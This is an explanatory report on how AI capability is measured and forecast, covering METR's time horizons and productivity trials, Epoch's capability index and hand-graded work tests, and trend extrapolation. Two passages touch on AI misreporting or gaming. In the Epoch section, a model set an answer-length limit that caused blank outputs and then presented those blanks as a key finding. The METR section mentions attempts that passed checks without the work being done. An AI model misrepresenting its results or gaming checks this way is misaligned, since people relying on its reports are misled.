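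Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for a user willing to rely on any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong. For a user who insisted on 99% confidence, it came last, behind much smaller models. This second result is weak because the eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from zero to one, and the study used BERT's predictions in place of real people's judgements. The models are also several generations old. The evidence that people expect human-like patterns of ability is much better than the evidence that larger models mislead them more.

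People make a similar mistake about what an AI will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, subjects predicted the choices that GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. Their average prediction was substantially closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual average choice. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reports that people also tend to overestimate AI agents' performance relative to their own.

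### Judging from daily use

Someone who works with an AI system every day sees far more of it than any demonstration shows. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tested whether such people can tell if AI saves them time.

Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. The programmers forecast how long each job would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that job. When they could, most used the code editor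 Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading tools in the first half of 2025.

| Source of the estimate | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| The programmers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The measured times came from the programmers' own records, so they knew how long each job had taken. But they did each job only once, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way, and their guesses were wrong by enough to make a loss of time look like a gain.

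The estimated slowdown comes from a small group and is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, several of them specific to the setting. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The trial is not evidence that AI slows down programmers in general, though many people cited it that way.

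A follow-up began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time that jobs took by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back jobs that they did not want to do without it. One finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem. AI was likely to help most with the missing people and jobs, so the true gain was probably larger. METR thinks AI was probably helping programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but cannot say how much more.

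Self-reported gains are much larger. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the value of their work with AI were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times the value without it, depending on the question's wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it quick to build things that hardly matter, such as an interactive dashboard for a small dataset. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the trial.

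### Questions to ask about a demonstration

Someone should first open and inspect the finished work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real freelance projects, one of which required a 3D model of a bathroom and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that the picture came from an image generator and that the 3D model was bare and misshapen. If the work holds up, six questions help establish how much the demonstration reveals.

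*How many attempts did it take?* If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A system that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries, and an audience that sees only the success will think it reliable. Success on a first attempt is better evidence, but a system that fails 19 times out of 20 will still achieve it one time in twenty. Ten successes out of ten are much stronger evidence, since even a system with a 74% success rate would achieve that only about one time in twenty. Some tests now measure repeated success. In one test of spreadsheet analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*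 (2026).

It matters who chose the example, because a company launching a product picks the results that make it look best. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's examples for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, included an operating system that the model built from an empty folder and that starts up on a laptop. That is remarkable, but an outsider cannot tell how many other ambitious projects the company tried. Tasks that someone outside the company fixed in advance are better evidence.

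*How much help did the system have?* Help includes human hints, practice runs and special software, and a lot of computing can take the place of skill. For the operating system, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies working day and night for eight days. A system can also fail because its software is poor. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra controlled robot arms to stand three bottles upright and succeeded in five of ten attempts. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all ten and took about a quarter of the time.

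*Was there similar material in the training data?* Becker and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server. The training data of language models probably contains many such servers, so the result may be correct for that task but a bad guide to work on a large, unusual project.

One way to judge a demonstration is to estimate how many hours a skilled person would need to do the same task. This lets one compare the result with others, including METR's time horizons. The estimate should come from someone who does that kind of work, because a layperson may guess a month for something a specialist would finish in an afternoon with standard tools.

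*Do small changes break it?* Humanoid robots dance and turn somersaults in promotional videos, but Brooks points out that they have practised those exact moves for those exact floors and walls. He doubts they could cope with a towel on the ground. To guard against this problem, the simulated robot test changed the room layout and lighting between practice and scoring. Anyone can test a chatbot the same way by changing the numbers in a problem or adding an unusual condition.

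### Applying the questions to Claude Fable 5.2

One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes several tests of Fable 5.2 by Ethan Mollick, who had access to the model before its release. In one, he asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a games console. Fable 5.2 used the code of the keyboard's two companion apps to work out how to light up each key in a chosen colour and detect turns of the knob. It then wrote six games, including the memory game Simon and one in which the player cracks a safe by turning the knob.

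| Question | Answer for the keyboard games |
|---|---|
| Attempts | One, which succeeded |
| Who chose it | Mollick, for an article about the new model |
| Help | One prompt and no feedback, but the apps' code was there to read |
| Similar training material | No public instructions for the keyboard that Mollick knew of, but plenty of simple games |
| Time for a skilled person | No measurement; perhaps a day or two |
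| Small changes | No test |

The answer about training data is the most informative, because the model could have copied Simon from thousands of examples but had to discover for itself how this keyboard communicates. The model also succeeded without feedback, which rules out the kind of help Brooks warns about, where the user quietly corrects the machine. So the demonstration is good evidence that Fable 5.2 can sometimes do an unfamiliar programming job of moderate length on its own, but it doesn't show how often. A useful next step would be to try ten other gadgets, including some without an app to read.

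If the guess of a day or two is about right, the result is also less surprising than it looks, because METR had estimated that a model released nine months earlier had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. How much any surprise should change a forecast is a separate question.

Mollick's opening example deserves less weight because Fable 5.2 could choose what to make and so avoid anything it does badly. He asked it for the most impressive thing he could share with readers, and it made a clever video in one attempt. His comparison to a human expert making a film with code alone may be fair. He also asked for a business that earns at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month, which is a much harder test because customers will decide the outcome. Fable 5.2 screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that uses public agendas from 201 local governments to tell equipment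 sales staff about coming park and water projects. Researching and producing the first issues was impressive, but he asked for income, which takes months to show.

Mollick concludes that the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He finds that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

### Grading real work by hand

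Epoch AI looks for such weaknesses by giving models its own staff's work and grading the results as it would an employee's. Early in 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand over three tasks from his job to the best available agents, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. The agents failed all three, he wrote in an article for Epoch AI. In October, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

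For each task, Epoch's staff wrote a list of requirements that a human colleague would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and each met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job. The requirements the models met may have been the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it.

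Some of the failures would be hard to spot in a quick look at the output. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. But Epoch had already dropped a simpler charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

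The November round included the new versions of both models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. Two Claude models met the standard Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

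A single index number can hide differences like this. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 because it was exceptionally strong in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Benchmark tasks also tend to be easy to mark and to specify exactly what is required, whereas Epoch's work often leaves that to the worker's judgement. Many users complained that the new Astra, as Mowshowitz puts it in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, can solve extremely hard problems and still struggle to work out what the user wanted.

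OpenAI's own comparison gave the opposite result. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost. The comparison is not quite even, since Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, and the models ran at different effort settings. Epoch's test is limited too, because it reflects the needs and tastes of one small research organisation and has so few tasks that a handful of them could account for much of the 17-point gap. It is a better guide to which model Epoch should use than to which is more capable in general.

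Grading of this kind is slow and expensive. Using AI models as graders would make it cheaper, but in the November round they rated their own output above better work by people.

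## How is a measured trend in AI capability built and extended?

Measuring a trend requires testing many models in the same way over several years, so researchers usually choose tasks that a computer can mark. Grading by hand gives a detailed picture, but only of a few models in one month. Researchers also need a scale that gives sensible scores to models from both 2019 and 2026. The percentage score on a single benchmark doesn't work, because either the old model scores close to zero or the new one scores close to the maximum. METR addresses this by using tasks of very different lengths, and Epoch AI does so by combining dozens of benchmarks.

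### METR's time horizon

METR's task collection from early 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as answering a question about a programming language's syntax, take a person a few seconds. One of the hardest, repairing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot, takes about 30 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

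METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can from the same instructions the AI gets. A typical task has about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that one programmer finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid successes, METR used an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

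The AI then attempts every task six times without help, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers at METR check suspicious attempts and correct the score if the model passed without doing the work.

Next, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the time *t* that the task takes a person:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

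The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each time the task length doubles, the log-odds fall by *β*. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The log-odds are zero there, so the horizon is 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup>. At 80% the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2<sup>(*α* − 1.39)/*β*</sup>.

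OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two numbers determine the whole curve. They are about two and a half doublings apart, so *β* is about 0.56. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and at 23% of ten-hour tasks.

Those percentages are averages over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate partly means that the model can do half the tasks, and only partly that its results on the same task vary between attempts.

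The 80% horizon is also less informative than it looks, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) points out that a model that improves only on the hardest tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks even though the model does them as well as before.

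In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon, *h*, against its release date, *d*, and fits a straight line:

log<sub>2</sub> *h* = *a* + *bd*

If *d* is in years, the horizon doubles *b* times a year, or once every 12/*b* months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and used this line to estimate the seven-month doubling time, with a possible acceleration from 2024. In that fit, release dates accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, according to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026).

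Nguyen and Fithian stress that the method estimates horizons without using release dates, so it does not force the points onto a line. They do question the assumption that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, difficulty rose steadily for most lengths but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. With this change, their estimates predicted success on held-out tasks better than the standard curve did.

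GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1, released in December 2024, had one of about 40. The best models thus crossed the whole flat stretch in less than two years, and some of the rapid growth in horizons during that period may be due more to the tasks than to the models.

### Log-odds and the size of a step

Log-odds are useful for ordinary benchmark scores too, because equal gains in percentage points can represent very unequal amounts of progress.

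| Change in score | Percentage points | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 0.81 |

At low scores, doubling the score is a step of roughly 0.7 or 0.8. At high scores, halving the number of errors is a step of the same size. A rise from 2% to 4% is almost as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as big as one from 10% to 12%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says that some forecasts were too low partly because forecasters didn't appreciate this.

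The mistake leads to large errors when the trend is extended. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year and then gains two points every year, it reaches 50% after 23 more years. If it instead gains 0.71 in log-odds every year, it reaches about 8%, 15%, 26% and 42% over the next four years and passes 50% during the fifth. A forecaster who sees only that the best system still fails 96% of the questions would easily miss the possibility of such fast growth.

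Steady growth in log-odds is still an assumption, and it works badly when a benchmark's real floor and ceiling are not 0% and 100%. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, guessing among four options gives 25%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so Lee puts the highest legitimate score at around 93%. A model that goes from 90% to 93% gains only 0.39 in log-odds but makes nearly all of the improvement still possible.

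### Epoch's capabilities index

The method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = *σ*(*α<sub>b</sub>*(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

*C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's capability and *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty. The function *σ* converts log-odds into a score between 0% and 100%, so the log-odds of the score are *α<sub>b</sub>* times the difference between capability and difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The slope *α<sub>b</sub>* is large if the questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then raises scores from near zero to near the maximum.

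These values aren't known in advance, so a computer searches for the combination that best reproduces the known results, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. If one model was tested on an easy benchmark, another on a hard one and a third on both, the third model's scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which makes it possible to compare the other two models. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks to keep such comparisons reliable.

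The scale is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The published index uses larger units, so the leading models of autumn 2026 have scores in the 160s.

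The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. To make these units concrete, Ho and colleagues compared capabilities with METR's results and found that a model with capability *C* has a time horizon of roughly exp(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes. The formula gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold annually, doubling about every four months. Some of the forecasts Naam criticises use this kind of conversion.

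Ho and colleagues also tested how well the index would have forecast progress. They fitted a straight line to the scores of the best models available at the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The forecast was slightly too low. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible, because AI companies were about to introduce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model.

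A small error at such a moment is encouraging, but converting the index to time horizons magnifies errors. A forecast that is 0.2 units too low on the index, which is much less than half a year's progress, gives a time horizon less than half as long as the true one. A one-year test also provides little evidence about the accuracy of a five-year extrapolation.

One weakness of the index is that it assumes one number can describe a model, but Anthropic's models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Another is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the result, even though the split adds no new questions.

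### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Extending a trend takes one line of arithmetic. A horizon of *h*<sub>0</sub> that doubles every *D* months will be *h*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*m*/*D*</sup> after *m* months. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 started from the five-hour horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months, from 5 hours |
|---|---|
| 7.6 months | 15 hours (Cotra's 20th percentile) |
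| 7 months | 16 hours |
| 5.3 months | 24 hours (Cotra's median) |
| 4 months | 40 hours (Cotra's 80th percentile) |

The median was a compromise between the long-run pace and the faster pace since 2024, and the upper end of the range was the faster pace continued for a year. Todd's forecasts, which often fell halfway between the same two trends, were also too low.

Claude Opus 4.6 was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Taken at face value, that estimate meant that the horizon had doubled in two months. Reaching only 24 hours by December would now require a doubling time of ten months, longer than the average since 2019. Ten more months of growth from 12 hours would give 32 hours at the slow pace and 68 at the fast one.

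Cotra's new guess of more than 100 hours went beyond both, and would require a doubling about every 3.3 months. Cotra based it partly on results from individual tasks. METR's collection had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. A model whose true limit was near five hours, the bottom of the confidence interval, would be unlikely to do that.

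The two measurements on their own are weak evidence of a sudden acceleration. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as *how to game the metr plot* points out, and the interval for Opus 4.6 was about as wide in proportion. Cotra's original range of 15 to 40 hours was narrower, relative to its median, than the uncertainty about the trend's starting point. That is more defensible than it sounds, because both models attempted largely the same tasks. An error in estimating how long a task takes humans would shift both horizons in the same direction, so we can be more confident that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 than that either figure is accurate. But a forecast of how long a task AI could really manage by December, rather than of what METR's chart would show, needed a much wider range.

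### Where to start the line

Trend forecasts disagree mostly because forecasters choose different fitting windows, the periods whose data they use. METR's seven-month doubling time comes from fitting all models since 2019. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* fits only models from 2024 onwards and gets a doubling time of about three and a half months. Starting from a time horizon of five hours, the first trend gives 54 hours after two years and the second gives 580.

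Fitting a trend to only recent results makes sense if the source of progress has changed. If reasoning models replaced an older way of making progress, results from 2019 describe a process that no longer drives the trend. But people may choose the starting point after looking at the chart, and a few models in a row can be unusually good by chance. Using an algorithm to find the break is one way to limit this risk.

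Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the trend of their capability index. The best fit was in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulations, the same procedure usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, so the result is weak evidence on its own. The case for starting the trend in 2024 is still fairly good, because METR's horizons also seem to speed up that year by a similar factor. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the index's acceleration, since the index doesn't depend on how long tasks take people.

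It is less clear whether the faster pace will last. The post that found the shorter doubling time forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that AI companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, and could not continue at that rate once it made up a large share of their computing spending.

So far there is more evidence of a further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, which is already the fast part of the earlier trend. Since then, progress on an index of benchmark results that Anthropic uses was 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth may have been unusually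 slow in the baseline period.

The estimate also depends on which models the forecaster can see. Anthropic earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone with only the public models could still see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The unreleased models make this single-jump reading much harder to defend. Outsiders who extend a chart of public releases therefore have late and incomplete data.

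Forecasters must also choose a success rate. METR uses fixed rates, but people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore defines the horizon as the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the usual 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The new definition is reasonable, since an employer would compare an AI with a person, not a fixed percentage. But its growth rate is hard to extend. As a model's success curve gets close to the human one, a small improvement can move the point where they cross a long way, and if the model becomes more reliable than the testers at every task length, the horizon is infinite.

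The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four different curves to the data from Time Horizon 1.1, and they fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. With data from only the early part of such a curve, tiny differences would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to leave an S-curve off the chart, but it also means that the chart can't be used to estimate how far away the ceiling is.

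### When the tasks run out

METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if the model fails at a good number of tasks. With few failures, little limits the estimate from above, so it becomes erratic, whereas a saturated percentage score stays near its maximum. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

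Small decisions in the analysis also start to matter. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less, according to a METR research note (2026). The human times are also least reliable in this range, since only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the January collection were timed with people doing them (METR, 2026).

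The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but people have to attempt each one to measure how long it takes. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task, about a month's work, would cost at least $8,000, and four attempts would cost at least $32,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks off from their jobs to do this.

It's also unclear what counts as a very long task. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. But Cotra observes that most work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Debugging a single failing test can't be divided, but a month-long software project often goes faster with several people working on different parts. If AI agents could divide any large project into 80-hour pieces, a model that reliably completed such pieces could make progress on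 projects of any size, and a 1,000-hour horizon would mean little more than an 80-hour one. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suggests an easier solution, requiring a success rate above 50%. Even the best models fail often enough that an 80% standard leaves room for improvement on the existing tasks. This would help, and someone who wants to rely on AI has good reason to prefer the stricter standard. But METR's two-parameter curve does not measure the 80% point separately, and the post that compared four curves argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long. A 99% standard would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

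The last model on the chart for the old tasks is Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that its 50% horizon was roughly 16 hours, at the limit of what METR considers reliable. The best 80% horizon had passed three hours in April, up from GPT-5's 25 minutes the previous August, although METR had changed its collection of tasks in between. The 16-hour result in May was already within Cotra's original range for December. METR can't use the old tasks to check the revised guess of over 100 hours, since it would not trust any result that high.

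On 20 November METR published an updated chart that added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, including some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The new tasks extend the chart's range, but a forecaster can't simply join the old and new series, because a different mixture of tasks can change the line's level and slope.

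### How far to trust the human times

A time horizon depends on how long the tasks take people, and METR's curve treats those times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the trend without that assumption, allowing for the small number of attempts on each task, failed attempts, and tasks that no person completed.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The original method averages only the times of people who finished, even though someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that. METR suspects an error in the other direction, because its testers are new to each project and a professional who knew the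 code would be faster.

People also differ in speed. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.6, this alone would give a horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

Errors that scale every task length by the same factor don't change the doubling time. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long, so the line on a logarithmic chart moves up but keeps its slope. The effect on dates is limited too. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so the line would reach a given task length about five months earlier if the doubling time is four months, or eight months earlier if it is seven. The choice of fitting window matters more over longer periods. Going from five hours to a month-long task of 160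 hours takes five doublings, which is 20 months if the doubling time is four months and 35 if it is seven.

An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best programmers, who finished them faster than a typical professional would, making the recorded times for long tasks too short compared with those for short tasks. If each recorded doubling in length were really 1.1 doublings, for example, a measured doubling time of seven months would be corrected to 6.4 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias with the public data and has asked METR for the information needed.

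## What does a higher point on the trend line mean in practice?

Even if a forecaster gets the starting point and the doubling time right, the forecast is only a number, and someone still has to judge what a model with that number could do in an office or a laboratory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the great weakness of extending trend lines for AI is that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which ability. They make this argument in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book about the dangers of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that a line that has been straight for years often stays straight for another year or two, but people mostly want to know what will happen in the world when the line reaches a certain height.

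Their example is perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each word that could come next. If the *N* words that actually follow had probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>N</sub>*, the perplexity is

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>N</sub>*)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Forecasters can predict next year's perplexity by extending the line of past values, but they can't work out from that prediction how well the model will play chess. To find that out, they have to train the model and have it play.

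The argument is convincing for an ability that nobody has yet compared with the measure. Once researchers have tested many models on both, they can fit a curve linking the two, as Ho and colleagues did when they converted their capabilities index into time horizons. The curve works reasonably well for models like those in the sample. For a much stronger model, the forecaster has to extend both the curve and the original trend, and either could depart from its earlier pattern.

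### A day's work for whom?

Time horizons avoid part of this problem because their unit, human working time, is already familiar. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* presents them as "an intuitive measure of real-world capability compared to humans". A day's work is easier to picture than a perplexity of 8, but readers may picture work unlike the tasks used in the measurement.

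METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer, with little or no knowledge of the project, could finish in two hours. A specialist may be as much as ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of roughly 16 hours could therefore correspond to work that takes a newcomer two days but takes the person who normally does it less than two hours.

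The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on a list of differences from METR's own 2025 paper. A program must be able to score the result, which leaves little room for open-ended work. The AI doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and one mistake seldom ruins the attempt. The environment changes little unless the AI changes it.

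METR's researchers turned such differences into 16 "messiness factors" and scored every task that takes a person at least a minute. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result, since the messier tasks are more like real jobs. But this is a success rate, not a horizon, and it depends on how long those tasks are. The result is also old, from when the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. METR accepts the underlying point, saying that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people assess the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it.

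Witkin's other main criticism is of the sample of human testers. METR recruited them mostly through its employees' professional networks, and the paper used 286 successful attempts on 97 of the tasks, or about three per task. There were also few tasks long enough to matter for the best models. In 2025 their horizons were between one and four hours, and *how to game the metr plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in that range.

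METR also paid testers by the hour, which Witkin thinks encouraged them to work slowly. But it paid bonuses for success and speed too, so the incentive was mixed. Suppose a tester earns $80 an hour on a task that takes people five hours on average. Working slowly for an extra hour earns them $80, finishing successfully earns a $200 bonus, and being the fastest earns another $400. The tester should therefore hurry unless they have no chance of being the fastest, in which case they do better by taking longer.

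Some of the tasks may also be in the models' training data. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of tasks that METR took from its largest collection. The tasks in eleven of these families had public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public without their solutions. A model that has memorized an answer gets credit for hours of work it did not do. This would raise the measured horizons and would distort the trend if newer models have memorized more.

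Even with a poor sample of testers, the chart allows a useful comparison between models that attempted the same tasks. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers, which is a fair warning against reading the hours literally but too harsh as a judgment of the chart.

### What is a 50% success rate worth?

Marcus objects that METR's best-known chart requires success only half the time, when unreliability is the central problem of generative AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. GPT-5's were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore more than twice as long as GPT-5's at 50%, but only slightly longer at 80%. METR replies that the two horizons have grown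 at very similar rates over several years, so it expects a similar trend at higher success rates.

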